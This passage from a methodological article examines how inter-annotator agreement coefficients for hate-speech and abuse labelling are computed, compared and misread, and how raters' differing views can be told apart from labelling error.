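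The 0.758 also covers few of the comments. Gaim and colleagues had 900 comments labelled twice and most of the others only once. They describe the 900 as random draws from each rater's work, yet exactly 450 of them carry the final label "abusive", and 17% are about religion, compared with 2% of the training comments. Either the draw was not a simple random one, or the later review of disputed labels changed many of them. Because the final labels are evenly split, chance agreement is close to one half for every coefficient, so Po was about 0.88, and free-marginal kappa and Fleiss' kappa would both be about 0.76. Fleiss' kappa would very probably be lower on an ordinary day's YouTube comments.

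Researchers sometimes also drop items after labelling because the raters disagreed on them. Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, started with 5,839 pairs of English tweets and kept 5,199 after removing those with three-way ties. If they computed agreement only on the pairs they kept, the figure leaves out the most contested 11%. Their English data also include about 1,000 posts from Reddit and Gab that only one person labelled, so those posts have no agreement figure.

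### Two rows that cannot be right

Some published figures contradict each other, and checking the arithmetic can reveal how. In *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020), Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues ran a small pilot for MaNeCo, a collection of comments from a Maltese newspaper's website. They suspected that people agree poorly on the question "is this hate speech?" because each person sets the threshold differently. So they asked one group of 12 raters that question, with the definition in Malta's Criminal Code, and asked another 12 a series of smaller questions about whether the attitude was negative, whom it targeted, and how the writer expressed it. They derived a yes/no label from the second group's answers, counting a comment as hate speech if it was negative, targeted a minority and contained a suggestion or a threat.

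Both groups labelled the same 15 comments. These are the published figures:

| Measure | Direct yes/no question | Smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 76.8% | 84.6% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.48 | 0.58 |

With unordered categories and complete labels, Fleiss' kappa can't exceed free-marginal kappa, so the 0.54 in the Fleiss row and the 0.48 in the Randolph (free-marginal) row can't both be right. With two categories, free-marginal kappa is 2Po − 1, which gives 0.54 and 0.69, the values in the Fleiss row. No other number of categories would explain the 0.48, because getting it from a Po of 0.768 would require 1.8 categories.

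The two rows are therefore almost certainly swapped, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.48 and 0.58. The label shares support this. Solving the Fleiss formula for S gives (Po − κ)/(1 − κ), and the shares can be calculated from S. About a third of the first group's labels must have been "hate speech", and about a quarter of the second group's. These shares are plausible because three of the 15 comments incited violence against migrants, three more were discriminatory without inciting, and the second group had the narrower rule.

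Assimakopoulos and colleagues wrote that Fleiss' kappa rose from "moderate" to "substantial" in the pilot. With the swapped rows corrected, Fleiss' kappa stays "moderate", and only free-marginal kappa reaches "substantial". Fleiss' kappa also rises by less, 0.10 rather than 0.15, because part of the rise in percent agreement comes from the second group answering "yes" less often.

It is doubtful whether even that gain would hold up in a larger study. If agreement varied from comment to comment with a standard deviation of 0.2, each free-marginal kappa, based on 15 comments, would have a standard error of about 0.10. The groups also consisted of different people. The researchers chose the comments to cover the whole range and included three that they had found ambiguous themselves, so neither the level of agreement nor the size of the gain is a good guide to ordinary newspaper comments. Hakimi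 and colleagues' TikTok pilots, which also replaced one broad question with narrower ones, suggest that the idea behind the scheme may still be sound.

### Recent figures that use alpha

Newer data sets often report Krippendorff's alpha, which nearly equals Fleiss' kappa on a large batch with complete labels and unordered categories, so the same conversion works in reverse. Dencker and colleagues asked whether English and Danish replies on social media were hateful, whether they were constructive (for example, by defending someone under attack), and whether they agreed with the post above them. Each question had three options, one of them for unclassifiable or unclear replies. The last column gives a range from the estimate with the correction for outvoted raters to the estimate without it.

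| Question | Language | Commonest label | Krippendorff's alpha | Estimated free-marginal kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful? | English | No, 77% | 0.46 | 0.61 to 0.70 |
| Hateful? | Danish | No, 85% | 0.58 | 0.78 to 0.83 |
| Constructive? | English | No, 73% | 0.45 | 0.57 to 0.65 |
| Constructive? | Danish | No, 82% | 0.36 | 0.57 to 0.70 |
| Agrees with the post? | English | Agrees, 39% | 0.50 | 0.51 |
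| Agrees with the post? | Danish | Disagrees, 39% | 0.55 | 0.55 to 0.56 |

The estimates for English are slightly less reliable than those for Danish, because the published label shares include the Reddit and Gab posts but alpha does not.

Dencker and colleagues call their agreement relatively low, which is fair for alpha. If they had reported free-marginal kappa, agreement on the Danish hate labels would have looked as good as in the best *AfriHate* languages. The Danish and Amharic raters are close on Fleiss' kappa, and the Danish raters are far ahead on free-marginal kappa, even though comparing the Danish alpha of 0.58 with Amharic's published 0.63 would suggest that the Amharic raters agreed slightly more.

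The ranking of the questions also changes. The Danish raters' alpha was about the same for hate (0.58) as for whether a reply agreed with the post (0.55). Their free-marginal kappa is much higher for hate, because most replies were plainly not hateful, while the agreement question had three common answers. On constructiveness, alpha is higher for English than for Danish, but the difference disappears or reverses after conversion to free-marginal kappa.

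Some alphas can't be converted. Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, had three raters judge each of 1,600 tweets in English, French and Greek as hate speech, not hate speech or "Unsure". They treated the answers as numbers, with "Unsure" halfway between yes and no, and measured disagreement by the squared distance between answers. A tweet with two votes for yes and one for "Unsure" then has an observed disagreement of 1/6, where unordered categories would give 2/3. Alpha was 0.54 for English, 0.65 for Greek and 0.74 for French. Without the individual votes, readers can't tell how much of each value comes from counting "Unsure" as halfway, so these values can't be meaningfully ranked against the Danish 0.58.

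Liartis and colleagues also report a simpler figure, the share of tweets on which at least one rater said yes and another said no. It was 29% for English, 22% for Greek and 10% for French. Calculating it requires no model of chance agreement, but the result depends on the number of raters. If 80% of people would call a tweet hateful and the rest would not, three raters will disagree about it 48% of the time and five raters 67% of the time. The published figures are therefore comparable only with those from other data with three raters per item.

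They also used the labels in older data sets to choose tweets that were roughly half hateful, so alpha is probably higher than it would be on a random sample. The new majority label matched the older labels on only 66% of English tweets, 72% of Greek ones and 57% of French ones. The new raters agreed with each other most on the French tweets, and the low match there seems to be largely because the older French data set used a different definition of hate.

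### Where verbal scales come from

In *Trollslayer*, García-Recuero, Morawin and Tyson (2018) had 163 people, most of them crowd workers, label tweets as abusive, acceptable or undecided, with at least three labels per tweet. They report an agreement of 0.73 and a free-marginal kappa of 0.59. They judged this kappa to be about at the recommended level, writing that Randolph usually regards a kappa above 0.60 as very good agreement. The two reported figures are consistent, since with three categories an agreement of 0.73 gives a kappa of (3 × 0.73 − 1)/2 = 0.595.

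Randolph's 2005 paper contains no such rule. With three categories, a free-marginal kappa of 0.60 means that 73% of rating pairs matched, and whether that is very good depends on which labels they matched on. Of the final labels, 69% were "acceptable". If the votes were distributed like the final labels, Fleiss' kappa would be about 0.43. This estimate is rough because tweets whose votes roughly cancelled out were also labeled "undecided". If only 5% of the votes were "undecided", Fleiss' kappa would be nearer 0.30.

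Some of the matching labels may also have been wrong. García-Recuero and colleagues counted deception as abuse, and found that raters easily spotted hate speech but did not recognise an account that kept sending strangers links to a doubtful fundraising site. Every pair of raters who labelled such a tweet acceptable raised the coefficient.

The most quoted scale is by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, published in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* (Honda and Ohyama, 2020) lists the six bands. Agreement is "poor" at 0 or below, "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" from 0.61 up to 0.80, and "almost perfect" beyond that. Landis and Koch recommended these bands as a guideline but acknowledged that they were arbitrary, and they did not base the limits on how labels of a given quality perform in use.

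Later papers tend to leave out that history. Gaim and colleagues attribute the bands to Cohen. They call their agreement on the sentiment of comments (0.649) substantial and their agreement on the topic (0.603) moderate. With 900 comments, the margin of error on each figure is roughly 0.04, so the data hardly support placing the two in different bands. The value 0.603 also falls between the top of the moderate band (0.60) and the bottom of the substantial band (0.61).

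A more serious problem is that people apply the bands to coefficients that calculate chance agreement differently. The table gives the observed agreement raters need on a yes/no question to reach 0.61, the bottom of the "substantial" band.

| Labels that say "abusive" | Po from random votes | Po needed: Fleiss' kappa | Po needed: free-marginal kappa | Po needed: Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
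| 50% | 50% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| 20% | 68% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 73.5% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 96.3% | 80.5% | 64.7% |

In the bottom row, random votes pass the mark for "substantial" agreement on free-marginal kappa and AC1, as would any set of labels with the same share of "abusive" votes. When only 5% of votes are "abusive", at most 10% of pairs can disagree, so Po is at least 90%, free-marginal kappa at least 0.80 and AC1 at least 0.89. Passing the mark therefore gives no information about the raters. Vach and Gerke's objection to using the scale for AC1 rests on this arithmetic.

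Descriptions such as "moderate" and "almost perfect" aren't comparable across data sets, even if everyone uses Fleiss' kappa, because the same raters score lower where abuse is rarer. If raters are right on 95% of comments and their errors are independent, their agreement is "almost perfect" (0.81) on a batch that is half abusive but only "moderate" (0.45) on one with 5% abuse.

For a fixed coefficient and a fixed mix of comments, though, a reader can work out what a value means instead of relying on a verbal label. On a yes/no question with evenly split answers, raters who are right with probability a get a kappa of (2a − 1)². The range from 0.61 to 0.80 then corresponds to raters who are right on about 89% to 95% of comments. This calculation assumes that each comment has a right answer. Where that holds, a researcher can decide what error rate is acceptable and derive the minimum coefficient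 from it. The minimum should therefore differ between a balanced pilot and a random sample of tweets.

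## Telling differences of opinion about abuse from labelling error

Deriving a minimum coefficient from an acceptable error rate makes sense only where each comment has a correct label. Raters also disagree about abuse because they hold different views, and a coefficient does not distinguish these disagreements from labelling errors.

### Why raters disagree

Careful people who wrote the instructions can still disagree. Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025), in *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse*, judged whether comments from banned Reddit forums inappropriately targeted a person or group. Each pair of authors agreed on only 78% to 80% of 248 comments, and the three had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.58. Crowd raters, five per conversation, scored 0.36.

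The three researchers then reviewed the comments on which one of them had disagreed with the other two. Sometimes they had applied different criteria. For example, a remark about a politician can single someone out without being inappropriate. Some items were ambiguous in themselves, such as the post title "Sunday Gunday: Self-Defense". Others depended on the earlier conversation, or included too little of it to show whom the writer meant. "Well, you tried" can be sarcasm or encouragement. A title that used an anti-gay slur about Pride month could be an insult or a gay writer's joke about himself.

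Barbarestani and colleagues give examples of each cause but no counts, so their list doesn't show which one matters most. Crowd raters also make simple mistakes, such as missing a "not" or clicking the wrong button.

Different causes of disagreement need different remedies. Better instructions help when raters apply different criteria, and showing the parent comment helps when context is missing. Adding raters helps with slips, because the majority outvotes them. None of these remedies changes what people find offensive, although detailed rules can get raters to set their own views aside while they work.

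### The same 0.67 from two kinds of disagreement

Suppose ten raters, five from each of two groups, label 100 comments as abusive or not. All ten agree on 70 comments. On the other 30, each group is unanimous but the two groups give opposite answers. Ten raters form 45 pairs, 20 within the groups and 25 between them, so 20 of the 45 pairs agree on each of these 30 comments. Po is (70 + 30 × 20/45)/100 = 0.83, and free-marginal kappa is 0.67.

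Now suppose there are no groups. Every comment has a right answer, and each rater independently gets 9.2% of comments wrong. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.908² + 0.092² = 0.83 of comments. Free-marginal kappa is again 0.67.

| Measure | Two opposed groups | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Free-marginal kappa, all ten raters | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Free-marginal kappa within each group of five | 1.00 | 0.67 |
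| Free-marginal kappa between the groups | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Comments with all ten raters agreed | 70 | 38 |
| Comments with one or two dissenters | 0 | 56 |
| Comments with three or four dissenters | 0 | 6 |
| Comments split five to five | 30 | 0 |

If raters made independent errors, a majority of five would be right on more than 99% of the comments. When raters come from groups with opposing views, the majority label on a contested comment only shows which group happened to supply more raters, and hiring more people from both groups doesn't help.

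Ten labels per comment are enough to distinguish group disagreement from independent errors, even if nobody knows who belongs to which group, because errors of this size would split ten raters evenly on only about one comment in a thousand. A typical crowd job, with three labels per comment, would produce much the same count table in both cases. If three of the ten raters label each comment, they all come from the same group one time in six, so about 25 of the 30 contested comments split two to one. Independent errors would also split about 25 of the 100 comments two to one.

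Delisle, Kalaitzis and colleagues (2019), in *A large-scale crowd-sourced analysis of abuse against women journalists and politicians*, point out that agreement below chance indicates a systematic split, caused for instance by controversial content or by raters who follow different rules. This is useful when it appears, but here the 70 easy comments keep the coefficient far above zero.

### Two aims for a labelling job

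Whether a split among raters is a problem depends on what the labels are for. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two aims. In a prescriptive job, raters apply one definition, written in the guidelines, whatever they think of it. A social media company that trains a model to enforce its content policy needs labels of this kind. In a descriptive job, raters give their own judgement, as they would in a survey. This suits a researcher who wants to know how views of hate speech differ. Röttger and colleagues argue that most data sets were created with neither aim, so the labels neither follow one standard consistently nor show a range of views that anyone can interpret.

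They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts from an older hate speech collection. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and each person labelled every post as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second judged whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second with only a short definition. The last two columns of the table were calculated from the published figures.

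| Instructions | Matching pairs | Fleiss' kappa | Free-marginal kappa | Specific agreement on "hateful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 73.9% | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Criteria, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Criteria, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

The figures also imply that each group called about a fifth of the posts hateful (20%, 17% and 20%). The detailed guidelines barely changed how often people used the label, but they got people to use it on the same posts.

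The values 0.20 and 0.15 are nearly equal but should be interpreted differently. In the first group, the 0.20 reflects real differences in what people in this pool consider hateful. The third group's 0.15 is a fault in the labelling, because the researchers wanted raters to apply one standard and the short definition didn't supply it. Raters in these two groups also tended to disagree about the same posts, which suggests that people given brief instructions fall back on their own opinion. The 0.78 shows that people can apply the detailed guidelines consistently, though they may not agree with them.

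| Question | Applying one definition | Recording the range of views |
|---|---|---|
| What does low agreement suggest? | Raters misapplied the rules, or the rules have gaps | Views differ, if slips and misunderstandings are rare |
| What does high agreement suggest? | The rules are clear enough to apply | The people in this pool share a view |
| What should follow a low figure? | Revise the rules, retrain, run a new pilot | Find out who holds which view, and whether they hold it steadily |
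| What does a majority vote do? | Corrects slips | Discards minority views |
| Who should label? | People trained on the rules | A sample of the population of interest, with dozens of raters per comment |

When the aim of labelling is descriptive, an agreement coefficient can at best measure how subjective the task is. Röttger and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of data quality or rater performance.

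A prescriptive aim doesn't guarantee high agreement. Dencker and colleagues trained their raters on a codebook that defined hate in some detail. For example, accusing someone of being hateful did not count as hate unless the comment also degraded them. Alpha on hate was still 0.46 for English and 0.58 for Danish. They attributed the low English figures to the known difficulty of the task and settled the English disagreements by majority vote. Majority voting is common, but when raters are meant to apply one definition, low agreement is also a reason to find out which rule failed.

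One way to tell differences of opinion from labelling error is to have raters record the rule behind each label, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. If two raters cite the same rule for opposite labels, its wording is probably ambiguous. If they cite different rules, the guidelines may need to state which rule takes priority.

### How much raters' backgrounds matter

Raters' beliefs can strongly affect abuse labels. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 American crowd workers how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five used African American English and five contained swearwords. The workers also filled in questionnaires about their attitudes.

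The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they rated the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57). Scores on this scale account for about a third of the variation in people's average ratings of those five posts. Ratings of racism also correlated with the belief that hate speech does harm (0.53) and with conservatism (−0.44). The raters' own race mattered less. Black raters gave the posts an average offensiveness of 3.85 out of 5 and white raters 3.59, and their ratings of racism did not differ significantly. More conservative raters found the posts in African American English more toxic.

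In a second study, closer to an ordinary crowd job, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. Among the attitude scales, only those for racist beliefs, free speech and the harm of hate speech were still linked to ratings of the anti-Black posts, and the link with free speech was borderline. Real effects of this kind are much harder to detect with only a few raters per post.

Toxicity ratings also depend on whether the rater belongs to the targeted group. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares ratings by members of that group with ratings by outsiders. Outsiders gave higher ratings than members to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. When the two disagreed about content concerning Latinos, Mexicans and Muslims, each gave the higher rating about equally often.

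A single coefficient gives little information about why raters disagree, as safety ratings of chatbots show. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.24 for these ratings and 0.27 for a large collection of toxicity ratings. Although these values are nearly equal, raters' demographics, especially age, predicted the toxicity ratings well and the safety ratings poorly.

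Disagreements in DICES can be real differences of opinion even though demographics predict them only weakly, because two people of the same age, sex and ethnicity can hold different views. Some are probably errors, though, since the alpha appears to cover all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues removed for poor work. Looking at one demographic factor at a time can also miss effects. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), race and ethnicity affected safety ratings only together with other factors, such as gender or the severity of the harm.

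Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, brought together eight data sets of safety and abuse ratings. These were the only ones they found, in a search that turned up 1,062 candidate papers, that recorded both where raters came from and their demographics. In a statistical model of the ratings, age, gender and ethnicity accounted for about 5% of the variation between raters on average. Cultural zone, a grouping of countries by their answers to the World Values Survey, also accounted for about 5%. Adding cultural zone to demographics improved the model's predictions in six of the eight data sets.

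Even with both in the model, about 90% of the variation between raters remained unexplained. Groups could still differ substantially, because the model estimates only whether a group is stricter overall. If each group in the two-group example called 15 of the 30 contested comments abusive, they would be equally strict and the model would find no difference between them, although they disagree on all 30.

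Saakyan and colleagues also looked for differences on single items. They sorted countries into four quadrants by whether their values are more traditional or secular and whether they stress survival or self-expression. For roughly 10% of the items, the majority in exactly one quadrant would probably have called the item unsafe. One of these was an angry remark about the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries objected to it, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did.

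The 10% figure is rough. It falls to about 3% if the probability must exceed 0.7 instead of 0.5, and a quadrant could count with as few as three votes on an item. Randomly shuffling the raters among the quadrants would show how many such items to expect by chance.

### Agreement within and between groups

If the researcher knows something about the raters, the most direct test is to compute agreement within groups and between them. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Whose View of Safety?* for DIVE, a set of 1,000 images that AI models generated from people's prompts. They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities, and collected 20 to 30 ratings of harmfulness per image.

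The group association index is the agreement within a group divided by the agreement between its members and everyone else. A value above 1 means members agree with each other more than with outsiders. In the two-group example, the index would be 1.00/0.40 = 2.5. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) gives the two parts of the ratio, and its index values match those for DIVE.

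| Rater group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.257 | 0.230 | 1.12 |
| White | 0.268 | 0.252 | 1.06 |
| East Asian | 0.233 | 0.237 | 0.98 |
| Women | 0.253 | 0.243 | 1.04 |
| Men | 0.238 | 0.243 | 0.98 |

Among the broad groups, only the index for Black raters remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The index was higher for young Black raters, at 1.39 for ages 18 to 27 and 1.30 for ages 28 to 43.

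Agreement was low overall, at 0.24, and not much higher within any group in the table, so most of the disagreement in DIVE is between people with the same broad background. Agreement was low partly because Rastogi and colleagues gave priority to images that earlier raters had disagreed about.

Small average differences between groups can still change which images get flagged. Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary safety checks by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 images that tested for bias, the South Asian, Latino and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 that the other raters would have passed.

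The choice of measure can also change which group appears to agree most. In DICES, Latino raters had the highest internal agreement of any ethnic group by a standard reliability coefficient, but white raters had the highest by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer.

Cross-replication reliability applies the same idea to two whole labelling jobs on the same items. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, compute it in three steps:

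1. Pair every label from the first job with every label from the second job on the same item, and find the share of pairs that differ. This is the observed disagreement.
2. Pair every label from the first job with every label from the second job across all items, and find the share that differ. This is the expected disagreement.
3. Divide the observed disagreement by the expected one and subtract the result from 1.

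With one label per item in each job, this measure is Cohen's kappa. A low value can mean that the two pools judge the items differently, or only that raters within each pool often disagree with each other. Wong and colleagues therefore divide the value by the square root of the product of the two pools' internal agreement. The normalised value is close to 1 if the second job behaves like a perfect repeat of the first, even if both are noisy.

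They tried this on four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, by raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur.

| Emotion | Cities | Agreement within each city | Agreement between cities | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

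Raters hardly agreed on awe, but they disagreed in fairly similar ways in the two cities. On contentment, raters agreed reasonably well within each city, but there was no agreement between the cities. A researcher who had worked only in Kuala Lumpur would have reported agreement of 0.64 and had no reason to suspect a problem. The method can't show whether raters in the two cities see contentment differently or understand the word differently.

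Wong and colleagues suggest having trusted raters relabel a random sample of the crowd's items. If the crowd workers agree with each other much more than the trusted raters do, the workers may have colluded or the instructions may be too simple. If they agree much less, the crowd may be more diverse, the guidelines may be vague, or some workers may be unqualified. Similar agreement within each pool is not enough, as the contentment example shows, so agreement between the pools is also needed.

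If abuse is rare, all these coefficients will be low, and the normalised value becomes unstable because it divides by small numbers. Replacing them with free-marginal kappa doesn't solve the problem. If every rater in two pools flagged a random 5% of comments, free-marginal kappa would be 0.81 both within and between pools, and the normalised value would be 1.

### Asking the same rater twice

Having the same person label a comment twice separates random errors from stable opinions. The researcher mixes some earlier comments into later batches and counts how often people repeat their own label. In the two-group example, everyone would repeat every label. If the disagreement came instead from independent errors on each attempt, people would repeat their own label on only 83% of comments, no more often than they match other people's labels.

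*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) compares how much people agreed with themselves and with each other when labelling tweets by sentiment. People agreed with themselves more than with others in every data set but one, where many poor Spanish labels reversed the order. The gap between self-agreement and agreement with others roughly measures the disagreement that comes from lasting differences between people.

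Differences that persist when raters label the same comments again are not necessarily differences of opinion. Someone who misread the instructions will misread them the same way next week. Raters may also remember their first answers, which makes them look more consistent than they are, so the repeats should come after a few days and many other comments.

### Publishing every vote

A data set with only majority labels allows none of these checks. The DICES release has every rating, with an anonymous rater number, the rater's demographics and the time taken. It also includes labels by safety experts, which differ from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. On 30% of conversations the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and on 4% the reverse was true. This one-sided gap looks more like a difference in standards than random slips, but it doesn't show whose standard is better.

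The distribution of labels for a comment is informative only if the comment has enough labels. If half of a population would call a comment abusive, five random raters will split four to one or agree completely 37.5% of the time. With 104 raters, the number left in DICES after removals, the margin of error is about ten percentage points. Few projects can afford that many labels for many comments, and the 641 raters in Sap and colleagues' first study saw only 15 posts. With three to five votes per comment, the distributions are useful across a whole data set but give little information about any single comment.

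Publishing details about raters also raises ethical questions. Delisle and colleagues planned to release as many of their labels as possible, but were still discussing whether to publish their volunteers' gender and location.

### Does human agreement cap a classifier's score?

Researchers often treat agreement between people as the highest score a classifier can reach. *Rule Writing or Annotation*, a study of marking noun phrases in sentences, treats the raters' scores against the reference labels as an effective upper bound for any system trained on their work. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* is that agreement between raters approximates an upper bound on classifier performance.

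In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) use simulations to argue that agreement between annotators does not set an upper limit on model performance. According to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), they showed that models can reach an F1 score of 67% where humans reach 57%. They also found that performance tends to be higher where agreement is higher.

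The earlier example of raters who are right 80% of the time shows how a model can do this. Two such raters match on 68% of comments. A model that has learned the underlying rule, perhaps because errors in thousands of labels cancelled out, matches any one rater on 80% of comments and the majority of three on 90%. After correcting for chance, the raters' agreement with each other is 0.36 and the model's agreement with one rater is 0.60, the square root of 0.36. The limit on the model's agreement with a rater is therefore higher than the raters' agreement with each other.

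Even when people sincerely disagree, the best single answer matches a random person's label at least as often as a second person's label does. If 60% of a population would call a comment hateful, two random people agree on it 52% of the time, while a model that always answers "hateful" agrees with a random person 60% of the time. The two rates are equal only if opinion is evenly split or unanimous.

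Still, no single answer can match more than 60% of people on that comment, and *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* puts the chance of scoring above 80% on at least 100 such items near zero. In the two-group example, a model with one answer per comment can match a random rater on at most 85% of comments, while a model that also uses the rater's group could match on all of them.

A classifier can also score above the supposed ceiling when all its labels come from one source. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports models that beat the usual agreement between doctors on brain recordings. It attributes this to one team having supplied the labels, so that a model could learn that team's judgement. An abuse classifier can do the same, and its high score would then measure how well it imitates one team.

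In Delisle and colleagues' study of tweets to women in politics and journalism, volunteers had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.26 on whether a tweet was abusive, while three experts had 0.54. Measured against the experts' majority labels, the volunteers' majority vote had an F1 score of 0.46 and a fine-tuned classifier had 0.47. The classifier therefore did as well as the volunteers' combined vote despite the volunteers' low agreement, though neither matched the experts' labels closely.

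### When "perspective" becomes an excuse

When disagreement counts as a finding, a team with vague instructions can present poor data as a record of diverse views. James lists subjectivity, unclear instructions and insufficient training as causes of low agreement, and a low coefficient doesn't show which of these caused it. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet fully separate sincere differences in DICES from rater error, poor task design and bad items.

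In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, detailed guidelines raised Fleiss' kappa from 0.15 to 0.78 on the same posts. Hakimi and colleagues' TikTok pilots and the MaNeCo pilot also suggest that clearer instructions raise agreement. Disagreement that goes away with clearer wording may have come partly from people understanding the question differently.

Clearer labelling rules reduce error, but they also suppress real differences of opinion because they tell raters to stop using their own judgement. If agreement rises after the rules are rewritten, that doesn't prove the earlier disagreement was error. Questions meant to record raters' own opinions also need careful wording. If some raters take "hateful" to mean "rude" and others take it to mean "attacks a minority", their answers will differ even if they feel the same about the comment.

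A claim that raters hold different views is much stronger if they give the same labels when asked again, pass test questions with obvious answers, and can explain what they objected to. It is stronger still if a known trait of the raters accounts for more of the disagreement than a random grouping does. Low agreement within every known group, as in DIVE, could come from either individual opinion or careless work.

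Before the labels come in, a team also has to record whether it wants raters to apply one definition or give their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues' third group was supposed to apply one definition, and its agreement coefficient was 0.15. A team with that result could easily have called it a survey of opinion afterwards, and the coefficient would not have shown otherwise.
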